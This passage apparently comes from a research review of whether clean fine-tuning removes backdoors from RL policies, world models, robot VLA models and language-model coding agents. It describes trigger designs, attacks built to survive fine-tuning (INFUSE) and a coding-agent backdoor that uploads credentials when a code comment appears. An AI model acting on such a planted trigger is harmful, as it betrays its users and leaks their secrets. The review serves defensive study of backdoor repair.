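| Clean data for fine-tuning | About 100,000 steps | About 10,000 steps |
| Length of fine-tuning | 50,000 updates | Up to 10,000 updates |
| Measure of the backdoor | Triggered return | ASR |
| Result | About 29% of the loss recovered | ASR of 4% |

TrojanTO got its better result with a tenth as much clean data, so more data cannot explain it. The total amount of fine-tuning was probably about the same. If Gong and colleagues used 256 records per update, their policies processed 12.8 million recorded steps during fine-tuning. The Decision Transformer processed 64 sequences of 20 steps per update, which also adds up to 12.8 million, but it went over each recorded step ten times as often.

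That extra repetition does not obviously explain the difference either. In the BAFFLE test on Carla-Lane, the policies also trained on each of 10,000 clean records about 1,280 times, assuming the same batch size, but fine-tuning recovered only about 8% of the loss. Driving from camera images is a very different task from running, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that something other than the amount of data or the number of passes made TrojanTO easier to remove.

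The difference in measures could account for the whole disagreement. The surviving response in the invented example above would give an ASR of 0 but might leave the triggered return almost unchanged, so the same policy could count as repaired in one study and not in the other. This is also the easiest explanation to test. Dai and colleagues already have results with the trigger shown every 20 steps, as in the BAFFLE fine-tuning test. Repeating that measurement on the fine-tuned Decision Transformer would give a share of loss recovered to compare with the 29%.

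If the triggered return did recover, the timing of the attack would be a plausible reason. A TrojanTO model learns the task from clean data before the attacker adds the backdoor in a fairly brief period of further training. In one of the Hopper experiments, the attack appears to have taken about 20,000 steps. If it took about as long on Half-Cheetah, the clean fine-tuning lasted half as long as the attack. In BAFFLE, fine-tuning lasted a tenth as long as the poisoned training, and the policies had trained on poisoned data from the beginning, so they had no earlier clean behaviour to return to.

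The type of model could also matter, since a Decision Transformer has no value estimate to correct. Behaviour cloning doesn't have one either, so a separate Half-Cheetah result for that algorithm from Gong and colleagues would be a useful check. If that policy kept its backdoor, lacking a value estimate would not be enough to explain the TrojanTO result.

The two papers differ in the attack's timing, the share of poisoned data, the type of model and the attacker's aim, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these four factors. Fine-tuning a Decision Transformer with a BAFFLE-style backdoor would hold the type of model constant, but on Half-Cheetah that attack succeeds in only 9% of trials, which leaves little to remove. Hopper would be a better choice, since the same attack succeeds in 91% of trials there with 30% of the trajectories poisoned. It would also test repair harder, because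 fine-tuning worked best on Half-Cheetah in BAFFLE too.

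## What removal costs in clean return: a sweep on a backdoored world model

Neither Half-Cheetah test measured everything needed to judge a repair, since Gong and colleagues left out clean return after fine-tuning and Dai and colleagues left out triggered return. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) measured both at six settings of clean fine-tuning and applied the same settings to an unpoisoned model. Only one setting removed the backdoor from a simulated walking robot without ruining its clean performance. At that setting, the robot's clean return was about 68% of what it was after the gentlest fine-tuning.

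### A backdoor in the world model, not the policy

A world model is a learned simulator. Its encoder turns a camera image into a compact internal state, and its dynamics model predicts how that state changes after each action. In DreamerV3, the system that Riaño and colleagues used for this test, the policy (called the actor) trains on trajectories that the world model generates, without acting in the real environment.

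The attacker controls only the world model and plants the backdoor there before the policy exists. A developer then downloads the model and trains a new actor inside it for a task of the developer's choosing. The encoder maps any image containing the trigger, a red patch, to one particular internal state. The dynamics model predicts that every action from this state except the attacker's target leads to very low reward. The actor passes through similar states during training and learns to take the target action there. It first sees the patch after deployment, when the encoder maps the image to that state regardless of what the robot is doing.

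The experiment still bears on policies because Riaño and colleagues trained a new actor from scratch after every repair and measured its return with and without the trigger patch. The repair is also the clean fine-tuning that a developer would try on an offline policy. Since each actor starts with no earlier training, any failure under the trigger must come from the world model.

Clean return might fall less, though, when a developer fine-tunes a policy directly. That changes the network that picks the actions, whereas fine-tuning a world model changes both the simulator in which the actor trains and the encoder it uses afterwards. Careless fine-tuning of a world model can therefore reduce the actor's performance in two ways.

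### The sweep over learning rate and clean data

The task is Walker, in which a two-legged robot must walk forward and can score at most 1,000 per episode. Before any repair, the actor scored 961 without the trigger patch and 42 with it, and it took the attacker's target action on every triggered step.

Riaño and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, over a thirtyfold range. They also compared two amounts of clean data, "Full" and "Low". They don't report how many recordings either contains, how many fine-tuning steps they ran or how many random seeds they used for each result, and they give no error bars for the sweep. The results can therefore show whether more data helped, but not how much data a repair needs.

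Each cell below gives clean return, then triggered return. The last column is calculated from the unrepaired returns of 961 and 42.

| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned model, repaired | Unpoisoned control, same fine-tuning | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $10^{-4}$ | 952.1 → 16.9 | 957.1 → 955.2 | −3% |
| Full | $10^{-3}$ | 811.1 → 65.3 | 863.0 → 845.6 | 3% |
| Full | $3\times10^{-3}$ | 647.8 → 669.5 | 155.7 → 121.0 | 68% |
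| Low | $10^{-4}$ | 963.6 → 48.8 | 957.2 → 953.8 | 1% |
| Low | $10^{-3}$ | 959.2 → 120.1 | 890.4 → 864.9 | 9% |
| Low | $3\times10^{-3}$ | 52.0 → 59.4 | 50.8 → 43.1 | 2% |

### Reading the sweep as a trade-off

With full data, raising the learning rate from the lowest setting to the middle one lowered the poisoned model's clean return by 141 points and raised its return under the trigger by 48. Going from the middle rate ($10^{-3}$) to the highest ($3\times10^{-3}$) lowered clean return by another 163 points and raised return under the trigger by another 604. Nearly all of the removal therefore happened between those two rates, and the sweep tested nothing in between. A rate of $2\times10^{-3}$ might remove the backdoor while losing much less than a third of the clean return, or the backdoor may disappear only once the model is badly damaged.

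With low data, the middle rate lowered clean return by 4 points and recovered 9% of the loss, the best result among the settings that preserved ordinary behaviour. It was still a poor repair, since the robot's return fell from 959 to 120 when the patch appeared. The highest rate closed the gap between clean and triggered return, but only because fine-tuning had ruined the agent. The robot earned 52 without the trigger and 59 with it, close to the 49 it earned with the trigger at the lowest rate, when the backdoor was working normally.

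The successful repair, which used aggressive fine-tuning, probably affected the backdoor itself rather than closing the gap only by making the robot worse at walking. The evidence comes from another of Riaño and colleagues' experiments, in which they varied how many steps ahead the actor imagines during practice, using a poisoned world model that they had not repaired. With 25 steps, the actor earned 659 without the trigger, so it walked about as well as the repaired actor, which earned 648. The trigger still cut its return to 42.

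A developer who doesn't know the trigger sees only the clean returns, and would normally pick the setting with the highest one. With either amount of data, that setting is the lowest learning rate, which leaves the backdoor working. Choosing a higher rate isn't reliable either, because clean return can drop while the backdoor remains. At the middle rate with full data, the developer would have given up 15% of the clean return to recover 3% of the loss.

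Developers would also need a reason to give up a third of a robot's performance, and few would do so to repair a model that appears normal. Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned world models with seven clean ones on tests a cautious user might run, such as how accurately the model reconstructs an image or predicts the next one. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal range on every test.

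### What the matched controls show, and one that went wrong

The controls help rule out the patch itself, a red square in the image, as the cause of the failure. At the lowest learning rate with full data, the unpoisoned Walker model earned a return of 957 without the patch and 955 with it, whereas the poisoned one dropped from 952 to 17.

They also show how much clean return a model that never had a backdoor loses during fine-tuning. With full data, moving from the lowest rate to the middle one lowered the control's return by 94 points and the poisoned model's by 141, so about two thirds of the poisoned model's loss has nothing to do with the backdoor. With low data, the control lost 67 points and the poisoned model only 4. Differences of this size are probably noise.

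The result for the unpoisoned control at the highest learning rate with full data is much harder to explain. Its clean return fell by 84%, to 156, while the repaired poisoned model's fell by only 32%, to 648. A backdoor has no obvious way of protecting a model from aggressive training, so the difference is most likely due to chance. If so, chance can change clean return by several hundred points at this learning rate.

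Clean return varies much less across seeds for models that have not been fine-tuned. Riaño and colleagues report clean returns of 957.8 ± 17.5 for unpoisoned Walker models and 961.3 ± 1.9 for poisoned ones, although they chose the checkpoint with the best clean return from each run, which hides some of the variation. The high learning rate seems to make the outcome of fine-tuning unpredictable.

The fine-tuning may have damaged the control's world model more than the poisoned one. Or the world model may be fine, and the actor trained in it may have failed to learn. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) reports such failures after training one agent 40 times on each of several simulated tasks. On a walker task, several runs had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those made none in the next 500 either, while the remaining runs varied little. Training five or ten new actors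 in each of the two fine-tuned world models would show which explanation is right. If most of the control's actors reached a return of about 650, the earlier return of 156 came from an unlucky run.

Repeating the sweep a few times might not be enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten Half-Cheetah runs with identical settings into two groups of five, and the two groups' learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount. Both studies concern agents that learn by acting, so the noise in Riaño and colleagues' setting could be larger or smaller.

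At the middle learning rate, both the poisoned model and the control did better with low data than with full data. This is another sign of noise, since extra clean data should not normally hurt. The low-data runs may have done less damage because they involved fewer updates, but at the highest rate they did more damage than the full-data runs.

The estimate of 68% is therefore very uncertain. Of the four models fine-tuned at the highest rate, three ended with clean returns below 160, and the fourth is the sweep's only evidence that removal can leave a working agent. We can be fairly confident that it did so once, because that model's triggered return of 670 is far above the 17 to 120 of the other repaired poisoned models, but a second attempt might easily produce a robot that can barely walk.

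Controls trained separately from the poisoned model have a further weakness, because they differ from it in more than the backdoor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their control, for which they deleted ordinary trajectories instead of the attacker's. The trigger's damage grew in two of the six control cases and stayed level or shrank in the other four. Because the control was a newly trained model, part of these changes may reflect differences between training runs. Researchers could get a closer match by planting the backdoor in a copy of a clean model, then fine-tuning both models on the same data in the same order.

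### Losing the attacker's action and still failing

Riaño and colleagues measure separately whether a triggered robot takes the attacker's action and whether it fails at its task. They measure the first by the cosine similarity between the robot's action and the attacker's target action, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. A triggered step counts as a hit if the similarity is above 0.8. They call it a "targeted hijack" when the action follows the target, and "triggered disruption" when performance collapses, even if the action no longer resembles the target.

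A trigger can sharply reduce return even when the robot's actions don't match the attacker's target closely enough to count as a hit. In one test, they poisoned a world model using a target for walking, then trained an actor in it to run. Under the trigger, four of the robot's six joints moved roughly as the attacker intended and the other two moved almost fully the opposite way, so the similarity was about $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$, well short of a hit. The robot's return still fell from 445 to 40.

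The same thing happened after some of the repairs that Riaño and colleagues tried on Walker. Besides plain fine-tuning, they tested fine-pruning, which switches off the units least active on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. They also tested attention distillation, which briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's internal activity, and adversarial pruning, which removes the units that most increase the error on clean data when disturbed.

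| Repair on Walker | Clean → triggered return | Similarity to target | Triggered steps that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 961 → 42 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 946 → 24 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of units | 947 → 42 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Attention distillation | 953 → 42 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Adversarial pruning, 10% | 564 → 10 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 920 → 22 | 0.12 | 0% |
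| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 197 → 6 | 0.16 | 0% |

Adversarial pruning of 20% of the units did not restore performance under the trigger, even though it eliminated every hit and reduced the clean return by only 4%. The triggered return was 22, even lower than before the repair. Near misses can't explain this, because a similarity of 0.12 means that the action had almost nothing to do with the target. The clean returns for the three pruning levels (564, 920 and 197) also vary in a way that more pruning should not cause, which again suggests that single runs on this task are unreliable.

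Experiments with incomplete versions of the attack help explain why the robot kept falling. When Riaño and colleagues left out the part that changes the encoder's response to the patch, the trigger had almost no effect, and the return went from 952 to 942. When they left out one of the parts that shape the dynamics, the robot no longer took the target action, but its return still dropped to 41. A repair that disturbs only the dynamics could therefore stop the attacker from choosing the robot's action without stopping the robot from falling. The Decision Transformer's repair appears to sacrifice much less clean return than the successful repair on Walker, but it too may have prevented only the target action.

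Riaño and colleagues ran the same repairs on LeWorldModel, which has no actor. Instead, a planner proposes many action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and carries out the best one. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* studies models of this type in the offline setting, so this part of the experiment is closer to offline reinforcement learning than the DreamerV3 part. The task was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must reach a goal.

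Clean fine-tuning reduced the share of hits from 95% to 39%, but the arm's success rate under the trigger also fell, from 10.6% to 8%. Its success rate without the trigger was 81%. The highest success rate under the trigger after any of the repairs compared was 16%, but pruning had reduced that model's success rate on clean inputs to 32%.

The paper attributes the remaining failures to the backdoor, but its controls only partly support this. On Reacher, the patch alone cut the success rate of a fine-tuned unpoisoned model from 81% to 52%, so even a perfect repair would probably leave the arm near 52% when the patch is present. Of the 73-point gap that remained after clean fine-tuning, about 29 points would have been there without any backdoor, and the backdoor caused the other 44.

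### A second world model, with the actor left alone

In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also tested repairs on a poisoned DreamerV3 world model, but they kept the original actor instead of training a new one. Their task was Finger Spin, in which a robotic finger keeps an object turning. The trigger is a magenta sphere that appears in the simulated scene halfway through the episode and stays for 16% of the episode's length. The attack also makes the agent continue with the target action after the sphere has gone. Before any repair, the trigger cut the return by 50.3%, about the loss expected if the agent earned nothing after the sphere appeared.

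Fine-pruning 5% of the units lowered clean return from 654 to 646 and reduced the trigger's damage to 31.2%. Pruning 15% lowered clean return to 614 and reduced the damage to 28.3%. In terms of triggered return, the two repairs recovered 36% and 35% of the loss, so the stronger pruning lowered clean return further without recovering more of the loss.

Recovering about a third of the lost return with a 1.4% loss of clean return looks far better than anything in the Walker sweep, but the agent still obeyed the trigger. While the sphere was in view, the average error between the agent's actions and the attacker's target was about 0.03 after either repair, compared with 0.02 without repair and 0.92 for an unpoisoned agent. The return improved because the agent stopped following the target much sooner after the sphere had gone. The 29% recovery that Gong and colleagues' figures imply for Half-Cheetah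 could have a similar cause. On Walker, by contrast, adversarial pruning eliminated the attacker's action but recovered none of the return.

Huang and colleagues also adapted SHINE, a repair method that looks for the features behind a policy's triggered decisions and retrains the policy to reduce their influence. It cut clean return to 438, or 67% of its original value, almost the same loss as the one successful repair caused on Walker. The trigger still reduced the repaired agent's return by 54.4%, and the agent's actions matched the target as closely as before. They tested each condition over only ten episodes. They also report no results for an unpoisoned agent given the same repairs, so this kind of retraining could lower any agent's return on the task by about a third.

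## Robot policies trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned by their users

Vision-language-action (VLA) models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Users routinely fine-tune them on their own clean demonstrations to teach a robot a new task, so a backdoored model often goes through clean fine-tuning even when nobody suspects a backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives depends heavily on the attack. In one comparison, three ordinary backdoors lost most of their effect, but one designed to survive fine-tuning still made the robot fail in about 97% of triggered trials.

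### What users download and how they fine-tune it

OpenVLA, the model in most of these tests, combines image encoders with a language model of 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 970,000 demonstrations from real robots. At each step it outputs seven numbers, of which three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid v, \ell)\big],$$

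where $v$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the recorded action. This is behaviour cloning with a very large network, so the results say more about the Decision Transformer than about methods like CQL.

Updating all 7 billion parameters takes a lot of memory, so many users train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze each large weight matrix $W$ and learn a small correction to it:

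$$W' = W + \gamma BA .$$

The scaling factor $\gamma$ is fixed. If $W$ is a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, then $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$. With a rank $r$ of 16, the user trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Ordinary fine-tuning can be brief. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which does not study backdoors, trains OpenVLA for 1,500 updates of general preparation and then only 300 on each new group of tasks, with rank-16 adapters and 20 demonstrations per task. Most tests of backdoor removal run for thousands of steps, so they may overstate how much of a backdoor such brief fine-tuning would remove.

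### An attack success rate that counts failures

*BadVLA* (2025) was the first study of backdoors in these models. Its attack makes the robot fail when the trigger appears, without aiming for any particular action. The main tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Three groups of ten tasks, called suites, vary the layout (Spatial), the objects (Object) or the goal (Goal), and a fourth requires longer sequences of actions (LIBERO-10).

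The paper reports an "attack success rate", but its formula doesn't count how often the robot takes an action the attacker chose. A clearer name would be disruption score:

$$D = \min\left(1,\; \Big(1 - \frac{S^\delta}{S_0^\delta}\Big)\cdot\frac{S}{S_0}\right).$$

Here $S$ and $S^\delta$ are the backdoored model's success rates without and with the trigger, and $S_0$ and $S_0^\delta$ are those of an unpoisoned model. The first factor measures how badly the triggered robot fails. The second lowers the score if the backdoored model also does worse without the trigger.

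The disruption score can be misleadingly high or low. In a later study, one comparison model succeeded in 76.0% of trials without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger did not reduce its success rate. Its disruption score was still 15.3%, because an unpoisoned model succeeded far more often. In one of the fine-tuning results in *BadVLA*, the score was low even though the backdoor still worked fully.

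### Two opposite results for the same attack

In that fine-tuning test, the researchers took models backdoored on one LIBERO suite and fine-tuned them on clean data from another, covering all twelve pairs of suites. Before fine-tuning, the models succeeded in 95% to 97% of untriggered trials on their own suite but in none on the others. Afterwards, they averaged 90.7% success in untriggered trials on the new suites and a disruption score of 93.3%.

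The lowest of the twelve scores, 71.2%, came from a model moved from LIBERO-10 to Goal. The score is low because this model succeeded in only 70.0% of trials without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for an unpoisoned model, not because fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. Since 70.0 divided by 98.3 is 71.2%, the first factor in the formula must have been 1, which means that the robot never succeeded with the trigger present. The same calculation gives a triggered success rate of zero for ten of the twelve pairs and at most about 5% for the other two. By this measure, clean fine-tuning taught the models new tasks without removing any of the backdoor.

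In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with the same attack. They planted several backdoors in OpenVLA while training it on 90 other LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned each model on clean data from the four suites, as a user would. As a matched control, they put an unpoisoned model through the same process. The table averages their success rates after fine-tuning across the suites.

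| Attack | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Disruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (matched control) | 96.4% | 95.4% | – |
| BadNet | 92.9% | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial-VLA | 93.3% | 68.5% | 27.4% |
| BadVLA | 87.1% | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| INFUSE, without its design for lasting | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| INFUSE | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |

BadNet, an older method, pairs a fixed patch in the image with a bad action. Adversarial-VLA trains the model to move as far as possible from the correct action. Zhou and colleagues designed the INFUSE attack to survive fine-tuning.

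With the BadVLA backdoor, the fine-tuned robot completed its task in 62% of triggered trials, whereas *BadVLA* implies almost none. Zhou and colleagues object that *BadVLA* assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning, which may well explain the difference. The attack itself includes 30,000 steps of training on clean data, during which the part of the model that processes images stays frozen. If the fine-tuning test in *BadVLA* also froze that part, it could not have removed a backdoor located there. *BadVLA* doesn't report which parts the test updated, how many demonstrations it used or how long it ran.

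The models also started from different training, since one had learned a single suite and the other had learned 90 tasks. The number of trials is a less likely explanation. Most success rates in *BadVLA* are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 trials per suite, and a robot with a true success rate of 62% would almost never fail all 60.

### How well the backdoors lasted on other robots

Even the ordinary backdoors did not disappear completely. For BadVLA, the trigger still lowered the success rate by 25 points after fine-tuning, compared with 1 point for the control. The remaining effect varied widely between models. On the Goal suite, the trigger lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 75.5% to 67.8%, but it lowered the success rate of π0.5, another VLA model, from 89.8% to 20.4%. Even if fine-tuning removes an ordinary backdoor from one model, a user can't assume it will do the same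 in another.

The INFUSE backdoor survived fine-tuning on every model that Zhou and colleagues tried. On π0.5, the average success rate after fine-tuning was about 91% without the trigger and 8% with it. On a third model, SpatialVLA, the disruption score was 91.7%, compared with 39.4% for BadVLA. These average scores are less informative because the unpoisoned SpatialVLA succeeded in fewer than 30% of trials on three of the four tasks. The result is clearer on the fourth task, moving an aubergine into a basket, where the success rate was 96% without the trigger and zero with it.

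The experiments also included a real robot arm, which had to knock objects over, cover them with a towel or put them in a box. The unpoisoned model succeeded in 29% of trials. After fine-tuning, the INFUSE model succeeded in 28% of trials without the trigger. With the trigger, it succeeded in about 5%, and the BadVLA model in 19%. Success was so rare even without poisoning that a trigger could do little further damage, so the simulated results are better evidence about persistence.

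### More training on the same task

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tested clean fine-tuning as a deliberate way to remove a backdoor. Their backdoor makes the robot pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate, regardless of its instructions. They count an attack as successful only if the robot completes this whole task, so their measure is a true attack success rate (ASR). They fine-tuned a backdoored variant of OpenVLA on clean data from LIBERO-Spatial, the same suite they had used to plant the backdoor, and ran 500 clean and 500 triggered trials at each setting.

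| Clean fine-tuning | Clean success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |

They caution that ASR probably fell partly because the robot became worse at handling objects in general. Judging by the figures, this applies mainly to the later steps. During the first 1,000 steps, ASR fell by 9 points while clean success barely changed, so fine-tuning did weaken the backdoor itself. Over the next 4,000 steps, ASR and clean success each fell by about 5% of its value, as they would if the robot were losing skill in general. There is no matched control to confirm this, but the pattern gives little reason to expect that longer training would have removed the backdoor.

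This result also weakens one explanation for why Dai and colleagues' Decision Transformer was easy to repair, which is that it had learned its task from clean data before the attack. The OpenVLA variant was also trained on clean data before the attack, for 150,000 steps, yet its backdoor kept 85% of its original ASR. The two results are measured differently, though, because the robot attack counts as a hit if the arm puts the cup on the plate, even if the arm moves slightly differently.

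A fall in ASR doesn't mean that the robot follows its instructions again. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that GoBA, an earlier attack with a similar aim, achieved its goal in only 35.6% of triggered trials on one suite but stopped the robot from completing its instructed task in 94.2%. The robot usually went for the wrong object and then failed to place it. Before fine-tuning, their own backdoored robot completed the instructed task in 3.8% of triggered trials on LIBERO-Spatial. They don't report this figure after fine-tuning, so some of the 13-point fall in ASR may come from trials in which the robot still went for the wrong object but failed to place it.

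*FlowHijack* (2026) tested a longer repair on a different attack. The attack success rate fell gradually but was still 67.7% on LIBERO-Goal and 55.6% on LIBERO-Spatial after 10,000 steps, with no loss of clean performance. This repair reduced attack success more than the 5,000-step test did, though the different attacks and models may explain the difference.

In preliminary results, *TMT* (2026) reports a "purification" method that raised a GoBA-backdoored robot's success rate with the trigger present from 0.4% to 94.8%, while its success rate without the trigger fell only from 95.0% to 94.6%. If this holds up, a backdoor can be removed from a robot policy with almost no loss of clean performance, which plain fine-tuning has often failed to do.

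The trade-off appears harsher in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and form the basis of many VLA models. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), clean fine-tuning left ASR above 83% for five of six attacks on one model. On another model, it cut one attack's ASR to 0.2% but also lowered the score for ordinary answers from 83.6 to 8.7.

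### Which parts of the model fine-tuning changes

Zhou and colleagues compared the weights of an unpoisoned model before and after fine-tuning on several sets of clean demonstrations. The part that produces the actions and the part that reads the robot's joint positions changed most. The image encoder, the language model and the layer connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less per weight, on average. Small changes to billions of weights can add up, so the researchers also measured how much each part's internal activity shifted. They ranked the parts by stability using both measurements.

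This pattern makes sense when a user teaches a robot a new task. The model can already recognise a cup and the instruction "pick up", so it mainly has to learn how to move. Clean training may therefore barely change what the model has learned about a trigger object. *ATAAT* (2026) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that clean fine-tuning mainly updates the weights that the new task uses.

Low-rank adapters could make a backdoor more likely to survive fine-tuning. For an input $x$ to a layer, the adapter adds $\gamma BAx$ to the output, so it leaves the output unchanged if $Ax = 0$. Training only on clean demonstrations does not teach the adapter to respond to features that appear only with the trigger. However, a triggered image is mostly an ordinary image of a table and a robot arm, so the adapter will still affect the robot's actions when the trigger is present.

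None of these studies fine-tuned the same backdoored robot policy both with adapters and by updating all the weights, so they can't show whether full fine-tuning removes more of the backdoor. *FlowHijack* apparently used adapters, and its backdoor survived fine-tuning, but there is no full fine-tuning result to compare. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two methods in language-model agents, but for installing backdoors rather than removing them.

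The effect of fine-tuning on a new task is also hard to separate from other differences between the tests. Learning a new task might remove more of a backdoor than further training on the old one, because the model has to change more. The results for ordinary backdoors in Zhou and colleagues' tests support this, but the twelve pairs in *BadVLA* contradict it. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a backdoored model on the old task and another on a new task, for the same number of steps.

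### Success rates compared with return

A LIBERO trial counts as a success or a failure, whereas a simulated running robot collects reward at every step, so a partly removed backdoor can affect their scores differently. Suppose a LIBERO task has five stages, such as approaching, grasping, lifting, placing and releasing an object, and the trigger lowers the chance of completing each stage from 99% to 90%. The success rate then falls from $0.99^5 \approx 95\%$ to $0.90^5 \approx 59\%$. The same weak disturbance could reduce a running robot's total reward by much less if the robot stumbles and carries on, or by much more if it falls and the episode ends.

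A policy can also improve with little change in its success rate. Zhou and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's gripper and found that fine-tuning had partly corrected the deviation that INFUSE causes, but the robot still failed almost every triggered trial. With a reward for partial progress, the return on triggered trials might have risen.

In these manipulation tests, the trigger is also usually present for longer. It is typically an object that stays in the scene for the whole trial, while Gong and colleagues showed theirs for one step in every 20. A robot arm that never succeeds with a blue mug on the table might do well if the mug were visible only briefly. To compare the two kinds of task, researchers would need to show the arm the trigger on a similar schedule and record how much of the task it completes, before and after fine-tuning.

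## Language-model agents fine-tuned on clean task records

Language-model agents, which use software tools for tasks such as fixing code or shopping online, also learn by copying records of completed tasks. A developer who downloads one can fine-tune it on clean records, as robot users do with VLA models. In the most detailed test, this fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of backdoored coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%. At 20%, an agent that encounters the trigger in ten different places will probably leak its user's passwords at least once.

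### Commands in place of torques

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads a task and writes a command, a program runs the command and adds its output to the text, and the model writes the next command. The text so far is the state and the command is the action. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a policy that maps observations to a distribution over actions, and its training data as recorded sequences of observation–action pairs.

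Supervised fine-tuning on these records is behaviour cloning from a fixed dataset, as with VLA models. The model learns to predict only the tokens (words or parts of words) that the agent wrote, not the output of the programs it ran. Reward affects only which records the developer chooses to train on, usually those in which the agent completed its task.

In a language-model agent, the backdoor's trigger is text, which an attacker can plant more easily than an object in front of a robot's camera. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes triggers that the attacker types into a request from triggers hidden in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The agent acts through tool calls, and a single call can delete a folder or send a password to a stranger, whereas a single bad torque command to a robot rarely does much harm.

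Studies of language-model agents measure task success instead of return, but task success is a poor measure of damage because an agent can leak a password and still finish its task. Boisvert and colleagues found that agents with a data-leaking backdoor completed about as many tasks as clean ones. When they changed the attacker's action to visiting another website, the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Because a data-leaking backdoor may cause no loss of task success for fine-tuning to recover, these studies rely on attack success rate (ASR).

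### A coding agent before and after clean fine-tuning

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) backdoored three models that fix software bugs. The trigger is a comment in the code, and the triggered action is a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker's server. They planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, and each pair shows the same situation with and without the trigger.

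They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of successful repairs, none of which came from tasks used to plant or test the backdoor. The fine-tuning ran for 3,000 updates of eight records each, or nearly five passes through the data. To measure ASR, they gave each model 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger and counted how often its next reply was the upload command. They measured ordinary performance on 300 real software bugs.

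| Model size (parameters) | Bugs fixed by original model | Bugs fixed after backdooring | Bugs fixed after clean fine-tuning | ASR before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 100% → 8% |
| 7 billion | 0% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 100% → 20% |
| 30 billion | 33.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 100% → 7% |

Fine-tuning the two smaller models weakened the backdoor and improved ordinary performance, whereas the repair on Walker reduced the clean return by about a third. But these two models were very weak to begin with. The 7B model fixed 20 of 300 bugs after fine-tuning, up from 13.

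The 30B model fixed 101 bugs before the attack, 20 after it and 16 after clean fine-tuning. A developer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop. The backdoor may not be the cause, since the same training without the triggered examples could also have damaged a strong model. The table has no matched control trained without those examples.

Zhan and colleagues report much higher figures in an appendix, from an earlier version of the experiment. They planted the backdoor with 2,500 triggered and 2,500 clean records and used the same fine-tuning procedure. When the trigger was in random places, fine-tuning reduced ASR from 100% to 40% on the 7B model and to 49% on the 3B model. In this version, the data for planting, fine-tuning and testing could come from the same tasks.

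Shared tasks may have helped the backdoor survive, but exact copies were too rare to explain much. Only two records appeared in both the planting and fine-tuning data, and only one appeared in both the planting data and the test. The 3B model kept more of its backdoor than the 7B model in the earlier version, but less in the later one. Each result for these models comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

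The attack success rate also depends on where the trigger appears. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the fine-tuned 7B model's rate was 2% in the main experiment and 51% in the earlier one.

Further training on the same clean records had little effect. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7B model's ASR from 20% to 17%, and it was still 16% after 800 more. Training on 4,871 new records instead lowered ASR to 2% after 3,100 updates. This suggests that variety matters more than repetition, but the new records also differed in showing failed repairs. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many bugs the model could fix afterwards. Reinforcement learning after the main fine-tuning changed ASR by at most one percentage point with randomly placed triggers, but with early triggers it raised the 30B model's ASR from 6% to 12%.

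### What partial removal means in use

If an agent runs the attacker's command with probability $p$ each time it meets the trigger, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ encounters is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 0.4$ and five encounters, this is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The table repeats this calculation for several of the ASRs that Zhan and colleagues measured.

| ASR | 1 encounter | 3 encounters | 5 encounters | 10 encounters |
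|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 7% | 7% | 20% | 30% | 52% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |

A fall in ASR can greatly overstate the improvement in safety when an agent can leak a password. Cutting ASR from 100% to 40% reduces the expected number of leaks in five encounters from five to two, but an attacker needs only one. By contrast, a similar reduction in bad steps might restore much of a running robot's return.

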